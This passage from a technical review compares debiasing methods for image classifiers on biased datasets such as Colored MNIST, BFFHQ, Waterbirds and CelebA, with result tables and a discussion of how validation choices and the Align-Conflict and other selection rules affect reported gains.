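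As the share of bias-free samples grows, methods that use them overtake CDvG, though the share at which this happens depends on the dataset. On Corrupted CIFAR-10, Learning from Failure is behind CDvG at a 1% share, ahead at 2%, and almost six points ahead at 5%. On BFFHQ, it is already slightly ahead at 0.5%, scoring 58.07% against CDvG's 56.80%. BPA does worse than plain training on Corrupted CIFAR-10 at 2% and 5%, perhaps because its clusters reflect something other than the corruption.

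Combining CDvG with Learning from Failure works better than either method alone in every column. When 0.5% of Corrupted CIFAR-10 is bias-free, Learning from Failure adds about 5 points to plain training, CDvG adds about 11, and the combination adds 18. CDvG's translation may make Learning from Failure's weights more effective by producing several versions of each rare image, so that the network can't memorise the image as easily. With no bias-free images, the weights add less than one point.

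Earlier methods generally fail when the bias-free share is 0%, but SoftCon is an exception in Jung and colleagues' appendix, reaching 34.06% on Colored MNIST and 25.90% on Corrupted CIFAR-10. SoftCon is a contrastive method that pulls together images of the same class with different biases. It relies on a model designed for the kind of bias in the data, an advantage most of the other methods lack.

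### Weakly biased data

Many real datasets probably have milder biases than these. *Improving Evaluation of Debiasing in Image Classification* (Lee, Lee and colleagues, 2022) compared eight debiasing methods with plain training at bias-free shares of up to 20%. The table shows some of its results on BFFHQ, this time with a test set of 1,000 aligned and 1,000 bias-free faces. The last column can be calculated from the two before it.

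| Method | 0.5% | 2% | 5% | 20% | 20%, bias-free faces only | 20%, aligned faces only |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Plain training | 73.46 | 81.47 | 89.42 | 95.47 | 92.92 | 98.0 |
| ReBias | 76.64 | 86.31 | 91.91 | 96.43 | 94.44 | 98.4 |
| Learning from Failure | 73.07 | 77.22 | 78.55 | 83.59 | 81.36 | 85.8 |
| DisEnt | 71.72 | 79.24 | 85.10 | 91.04 | 89.32 | 92.8 |
| BiasEnsemble | 69.61 | 80.09 | 79.80 | 89.60 | 90.48 | 88.7 |

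The data are still biased when 20% of the samples are bias-free, since plain training does five points better on aligned faces than on bias-free ones. But the three methods that emphasise hard samples all do worse than plain training, even on the bias-free faces they are meant to help.

With the weights from the earlier invented example, 0.09 for an aligned image and 0.75 for a bias-free one, the 3,600 bias-free training images in this version of BFFHQ would get about two thirds of the total weight, and the 14,400 aligned images would get the rest. In a two-class task, training starts to reward the reversed rule, here that women are old and men are young, once the bias-free images have more than half the weight.

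Uneven weights also waste data. The variance of a weighted average over $n$ images is roughly that of an unweighted average over

$$n_{\text{eff}} = \frac{\big(\sum_i w_i\big)^2}{\sum_i w_i^2}$$

images. With these weights, 18,000 images are worth about 7,500. That is a price worth paying when plain training fails on bias-free samples, but here plain training already classifies 93% of them correctly.

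Learning from Failure lost about 12 points on both bias-free and aligned faces, which suggests that it wasted data or chose samples badly. If it had learned the bias in reverse, its accuracy would have risen on bias-free faces and fallen on aligned ones. BiasEnsemble is slightly more accurate on bias-free faces than on aligned ones, so it may have over-corrected.

The choice of samples gets worse because the biased model also learns from the bias-free images. In a separate BFFHQ experiment, Lee and colleagues found that Learning from Failure's ResNet18 biased model classified 74% of the bias-free validation faces correctly. Judging by the matching test scores, 1% of the training images were bias-free. At 20%, the biased model has twenty times as many to learn from, so probably many of the faces it still misclassifies are hard for other reasons, such as poor lighting or an ambiguous age.

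Replacing the biased model's ResNet18 with a weaker, small feed-forward network raised the main model's unbiased accuracy from 73.37% to 80.47%. The biased model's accuracy on bias-free validation faces fell to 57%.

ReBias penalises dependence between models and does not reweight images, so it avoids this problem. It had the highest unbiased accuracy on BFFHQ at every share. This is unexpected because its auxiliary model targets texture and colour, whereas the bias in BFFHQ is gender. Small patches of an image may reveal gender through makeup or a beard, or the penalty may simply be useful regularisation.

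At a bias-free share of 20%, no method beat plain training by even one point on any of the four datasets, and plain training scored highest on Colored MNIST. In these tests, debiasing helps little at that share, and the wrong method can lower the score by more than ten points.

### When papers disagree

Results for the same method can differ greatly between papers. On Colored MNIST with 0.5% bias-free samples, Jung and colleagues report 70.47% for ReBias, 31 points above plain training, while Lee and colleagues report 21.62%, 13 points below it. With 2% bias-free samples, the figures are 92.91% and 47.04%.

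The difference must lie mainly in how each team ran ReBias. The dataset is an unlikely cause, because the two papers agree to within five points on plain training, Learning from Failure and DisEnt. Lee and colleagues used a feed-forward network for Colored MNIST, partly because it separated the methods more clearly than a convolutional network at three of the five bias-free shares. ReBias restricts its auxiliary model to small patches, which suits convolutional networks. But Jung and colleagues also describe a feed-forward network for this dataset, so the architecture may not explain the whole difference.

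Bahng and colleagues reported a gain of almost five points for ReBias on ImageNet-A. That gain also disappears in a second test, where Jung and colleagues list 30.5% for both plain training and ReBias.

Most of the apparent disagreement on BFFHQ comes from the test set. With a bias-free share of 0.5%, plain training scores 52.40% in Jung and colleagues' paper, which tests only on bias-free faces, and 73.46% in Lee and colleagues' paper, which tests on all faces. Lee and colleagues measured 48.78% on bias-free faces alone. The choice of test set can also change the ranking of methods. In Lee and colleagues' results at 0.5%, Learning from Failure is slightly behind plain training on all faces but almost four points ahead on bias-free faces.

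Jung and colleagues' own paper has two tables for 0%, and they disagree about two methods.

| Method and table | Colored MNIST | Corrupted CIFAR-10 | BFFHQ |
|---|---|---|---|
| ReBias, main table | 14.64 | 21.93 | 43.47 |
| ReBias, appendix | 12.72 | 14.40 | 38.73 |
| CDvG, main table | 96.16 | 28.44 | 48.80 |
| CDvG, appendix | 95.97 | 31.24 | 42.80 |

In the main text, ReBias does six points better than plain training on Corrupted CIFAR-10, but in the appendix it does worse. CDvG's gain on BFFHQ is 11 points in the main text and 5 in the appendix. The appendix gives accuracy at the end of training, while the main text does not state when accuracy was measured. The figures for plain training, Learning from Failure and DisEnt are the same in both tables, so a different stopping point does not easily explain why the others differ. CDvG leads on coloured digits in both tables.

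A third table tests the newer translator, StarGAN v2, on Corrupted CIFAR-10. Its 0% row has the same figures for plain training (20.87%) and the original CDvG (31.50%) as the main table's 0.5% row, so it is almost certainly mislabelled. If so, the newer translator's 32.30% is a gain of less than one point at 0.5%, and the paper has no evidence that a better translator helps at 0%.

### Validation data that favour the biased model

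All these methods have settings, such as the learning rate, the strength of a penalty or when to stop training. Researchers usually choose them by holding out a random part of the training data and keeping the model that does best on it. On biased data, this favours models that rely on the bias. On Colored MNIST with a bias-free share of 0.5%, a model that predicts the digit from colour alone scores 99.5% on the held-out data and beats a network that recognises 96% of digits in any colour.

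Many methods that train without bias labels still use those labels for validation, to choose their settings. Liu and colleagues measured how much this matters by tuning three such methods either for average accuracy or for worst-group accuracy, which requires the labels. One of the three, CVaR DRO, trains on the fraction of samples with the highest current loss. The table gives worst-group test accuracy.

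| Method | Waterbirds, tuned for average | Waterbirds, tuned for worst group | CelebA, tuned for average | CelebA, tuned for worst group |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CVaR DRO | 62.0% | 75.9% | 36.1% | 64.4% |
| Learning from Failure | 44.1% | 78.0% | 24.4% | 77.2% |
| Just Train Twice | 62.5% | 86.7% | 40.6% | 81.1% |

Without the labels, all three score below the 72.6% and 47.2% that Liu and colleagues report for plain training, although Liu and colleagues used the labels to tune plain training too. Tuning for average accuracy usually selected weaker regularisation and longer training, which both help a network memorise bias-free samples. Just Train Twice is especially dependent on the labels because it needs both the right time to stop training its first network and the right number of times to repeat the error set. Ciranni and colleagues give this dependence as one reason for training their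 biased model on generated images.

A small labelled set can be enough to choose a method's settings. Just Train Twice still reached 86.9% with a tenth of the Waterbirds validation set (119 images), and 76.0% with a twentieth. But that validation set is artificially balanced, so about 60 of the 119 images are bias-free. A random sample of the same size from the training set would contain about six.

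Plain training also benefits from careful tuning. Tsirigotis, Monteiro and colleagues (2023), in *Group Robust Classification Without Any Group Information*, reprint results in which plain training tuned with bias labels reached 86.7% on Waterbirds, the same as Just Train Twice, and 77.8% on CelebA. They also list the 72.6% from Liu and colleagues as plain training without bias labels, although Liu and colleagues used the labels to tune it. Part of a debiasing method's reported gain may therefore come from a more thorough search for settings.

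*Spurious Correlation-Aware Embedding Regularization for Worst-Group Robustness* (2025) still used group annotations to choose the final model for every method in its comparison, including those that train without them. This treats the methods equally but does not show how they would perform without the labels. *ShortcutProbe* (2025) points out that validation labels also specify which biases a method should address. The labels therefore supply the information that, according to the theorem of Lin and colleagues, pooled training data cannot provide.

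### The Align-Conflict score

Lee and colleagues found that the papers introducing ReBias, Learning from Failure and DisEnt did not specify how they chose their settings. They propose a common rule, the Align-Conflict score. If $a$ is a model's accuracy on the aligned validation samples and $c$ its accuracy on the bias-free ones, the score is their harmonic mean,

$$\mathrm{AC} = \frac{2ac}{a+c}.$$

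The Align-Conflict score is a harmonic mean, so it is low if accuracy on either aligned or bias-free samples is low. Suppose one model correctly classifies 99% of aligned samples and 40% of bias-free samples, and another correctly classifies 95% and 70%. On a validation set with 1% bias-free samples, the first model has the higher ordinary accuracy (98.4% to 94.8%), but the second has the higher Align-Conflict score (81% to 57%).

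The validation set can be a random sample, so the rule does not take extra bias-free images out of the training set to balance it. But someone must label each validation sample as aligned or bias-free, which Lee and colleagues acknowledge as a limitation. The score is also undefined when the validation set contains no bias-free samples.

The next table compares two ways to choose settings, the score and ordinary validation accuracy. Each figure is unbiased test accuracy, averaged over plain training and the eight debiasing methods.

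| Dataset and bias-free share | Chosen by ordinary accuracy | Chosen by Align-Conflict score |
|---|---|---|
| Colored MNIST, 0.5% | 32.04% | 41.34% |
| Waterbirds, 0.5% | 60.77% | 66.40% |
| BFFHQ, 0.5% | 74.35% | 74.25% |
| Colored MNIST, 20% | 91.28% | 91.34% |
| Waterbirds, 20% | 76.63% | 78.13% |
| BFFHQ, 20% | 93.14% | 93.14% |

The score matters most when bias-free samples are rare, but it is also least precise then. At a bias-free share of 0.5%, the BFFHQ validation set has only ten bias-free faces, so a single face changes $c$ by ten points. That may be why the score made no difference on BFFHQ, although it helped on Waterbirds with only six bias-free images.

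### Worst-class accuracy

Yang and colleagues ran the largest test of selection without bias labels, in the benchmark of 20 algorithms mentioned earlier. They compared rules for deciding when to stop training by measuring how much worst-group accuracy each rule lost relative to an ideal choice. These are some of their results, in percentage points.

| Rule | CelebA | CheXpert | MetaShift | Average over six datasets |
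|---|---|---|---|---|
| Highest accuracy on the worst class | −5.0 | −0.4 | −1.5 | −1.8 |
| Highest accuracy averaged over classes | −4.4 | −1.3 | −1.7 | −2.7 |
| Highest overall accuracy | −18.6 | −30.9 | −1.9 | −15.0 |

Worst-class accuracy loses little, and Yang and colleagues conclude that bias labels may be unnecessary for validation once there is a good selection rule.

This conclusion probably depends on the datasets. Worst-class accuracy is sensitive to a model neglecting a rare class, and blond hair in CelebA and several of the medical diagnoses are rare. It is much less sensitive to a bias that affects all classes equally. In Colored MNIST with a 0.5% bias-free share, a model that classifies by colour gets 99.5% of every class right, so worst-class accuracy would still select it. MetaShift is the only one of the six datasets that Yang and colleagues list as having a spurious correlation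 but no class imbalance, and the choice of selection rule hardly mattered there.

Their main comparison uses no bias labels for training or validation. Averaged over 12 datasets, worst-group accuracy was 59.9% for plain training, 60.1% for Just Train Twice and 52.9% for Learning from Failure. On CelebA, Just Train Twice reached 48.3%, compared with 81.1% when Liu and colleagues tuned it with bias labels. Retraining only the last layer on data with balanced classes averaged 66.1%, so correcting class imbalance helped more than looking for bias-free samples.

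None of the algorithms made real progress on datasets where the test set contains attribute values missing from training, which is the benchmark's closest case to a bias-free share of 0%. Yang and colleagues also found that models with higher worst-group accuracy tended to have lower worst-case precision. Precision is the share of a model's predictions of a class that are correct, and the worst case is the class where that share is lowest. In diagnosis, lower precision means more false alarms, so even the model that truly has the highest worst-group accuracy can be unsuitable.

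### A biased network as the yardstick

Tsirigotis and colleagues propose unsupervised logit adjustment (uLA), which uses a biased network's predictions in place of bias labels for both training and validation.

1. Pretrain a network on the training images without their labels, by self-supervised learning.
2. Freeze it and train a linear classifier on its features to predict the class. This is the biased network.
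3. Fine-tune a copy of the pretrained network as the main model, with its class scores adjusted by how often each class occurs together with the biased network's prediction.

If $h(x)_y$ is the main model's score for class $y$ and $\hat b(x)$ is the class that the biased network predicts, training uses

$$p(y \mid x) \propto \exp\big(h(x)_y + \eta \log \hat p(y \mid \hat b(x))\big).$$

The second term works like the auxiliary prediction in a product of experts, so learning the same cue as the biased network does little to reduce the main model's loss. At $\eta = 0$, the method reduces to plain fine-tuning. At test time, the model uses only $h$.

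To choose settings, Tsirigotis and colleagues sort the validation images by their true label $y$ and the biased network's prediction $\hat b$. With $K$ classes, this gives $K^2$ cells, and the selection score is the average accuracy over them,

$$\frac{1}{K^2}\sum_{y,\hat b}\mathrm{Acc}_{y,\hat b}.$$

If the biased network follows colour exactly, a pure colour rule gets everything right in the ten cells where $y = \hat b$ and everything wrong in the other ninety. Its average accuracy over the cells is 10%, while a network that recognises 96% of digits in any colour scores 96%. Ordinary accuracy would favour the colour rule. For tasks with few classes, the score is the accuracy in the worst cell instead.

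The rule can use only the cells that contain images. In the Colored MNIST validation set that Lee and colleagues used at 0.5%, 30 bias-free images would be spread over 90 cells, leaving at least 60 empty. If the biased network also classifies the bias-free images correctly, the score becomes ordinary accuracy. To prevent this, Tsirigotis and colleagues use only a linear classifier in the second step. On Corrupted CIFAR-10 at 1%, the correlation between their score and test accuracy across settings was 0.82, but only 0.69 when they trained the whole biased network on the labels.

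uLA reached 86.1% worst-group accuracy on Waterbirds and 86.5% on CelebA without any bias labels, close to or above Just Train Twice with labelled validation data. On Corrupted CIFAR-10, a version with default settings reached 62.49% unbiased accuracy at 1%, against 38.30% for group DRO. At 0.5%, uLA fell to 34.39%, only about one point above group DRO.

### Missing combinations

Tsirigotis and colleagues also built a test in which some groups are absent from both training and validation. It uses photographs of a robot arm holding a coloured object, and the task is to name the object's shape. Each shape appears in only some of the six colours during training, but the test set contains every combination of shape and colour. The second row of the table shows the share of combinations that also occur in training, and the rest shows unbiased accuracy.

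| | 2 colours per shape | 3 colours | 4 colours | 5 colours |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Combinations seen in training | 33.3% | 50.0% | 66.7% | 83.3% |
| Plain training | 31.94% | 47.68% | 71.94% | 83.10% |
| Group DRO, with bias labels | 31.23% | 46.01% | 69.68% | 82.18% |
| Just Train Twice | 31.89% | 48.93% | 67.78% | 83.31% |
| uLA | 59.58% | 80.53% | 91.11% | 98.05% |

Plain training, group DRO and Just Train Twice score about as high as a model that recognises every combination in its training data and no others. Bias labels cannot help group DRO with groups that have no training examples, as was also the case at a bias-free share of 0%.

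This test is easier than Colored MNIST with a bias-free share of 0%. Most colours occur with more than one shape, so the network cannot fit the training labels from colour alone and has to learn something about shape. uLA's success is also weak evidence that its adjustment of the scores helps. A version with true bias labels did much better on this task, so the biased network had not recovered colour well. Tsirigotis and colleagues attribute uLA's gain to the self-supervised pretraining.

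### Newer methods that tune without labels

Zheng, Ye and Zhang (2025), in *NeuronTune*, look for the bias in the individual units of a trained network's last hidden layer. For each unit $i$ and class $y$, they compare its typical activation on misclassified and correctly classified images of that class:

$$\delta_i^y = \mathrm{median}(\text{misclassified}) - \mathrm{median}(\text{correctly classified}).$$

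Suppose that a network misclassifies waterbirds on land. A unit that responds to land is more active on those images than on the waterbirds it gets right, so its $\delta$ is positive. NeuronTune sets every unit with a positive $\delta$ for any class to zero and retrains the last layer on data with balanced classes. It repeats these steps and keeps the model with the highest value of

$$\mathrm{SFit} = \sum_{i,y} |\delta_i^y|.$$

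A high value means the activations clearly separate errors from correct answers. Zheng and colleagues associate a low value with memorisation and report that selecting models with a high value yields robust ones in practice. Their theorems cover the choice of units, not this selection rule.

The next table shows worst-group accuracy for each choice of data used to find the biased units. In the first three rows, the last layer is retrained on the training set.

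| Version | Waterbirds | CelebA |
|---|---|---|
| Class-balanced retraining only | 82.7% | 53.9% |
| Biased units found on the training set | 78.0% | 58.5% |
| Biased units found on the validation set | 92.2% | 83.1% |
| Validation set split between finding units and retraining | 92.5% | 87.3% |

Deep Feature Reweighting reached 92.4% and 87.0% in this comparison, so NeuronTune does about as well without bias labels. It needs held-out images because a network that has memorised its training set makes few informative errors on it. As with NSF, CelebA is a better test than Waterbirds, whose validation set is balanced. On CelebA, NeuronTune gained 29 points over class-balanced retraining. If the held-out images contained no bias-free samples, the errors would have other causes and $\delta$ would mark other units.

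Two methods from 2026 avoid tuning on bias labels in other ways. Garg and colleagues tune their classification trees on the lowest accuracy among the groups the method infers, so the Waterbirds and CelebA results given earlier used no bias labels for tuning. How well this works depends on how good the inferred groups are. When Delzer and Bender used inferred groups to choose among models on the Follicles images, the choice became about as arbitrary as picking at random.

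*Perturbation Sensitivity at Convergence* (Kumar, 2026) removes the need to choose when to stop training the first network, the choice that makes Just Train Twice hard to tune. The method lets that network finish training and then applies a fixed perturbation to every training image. Predictions flip far more often for bias-free images than for aligned ones. According to Kumar, the network handles aligned images with one shared rule but fits each bias-free image separately, which makes its predictions for bias-free images fragile. On Waterbirds, using the detected images to rebalance the training data raised worst-group accuracy from 57.3% to 80.8%. Rebalancing with true group labels reached 85.8%. A network also has to memorise mislabelled images one by one, so the test would probably select those too.
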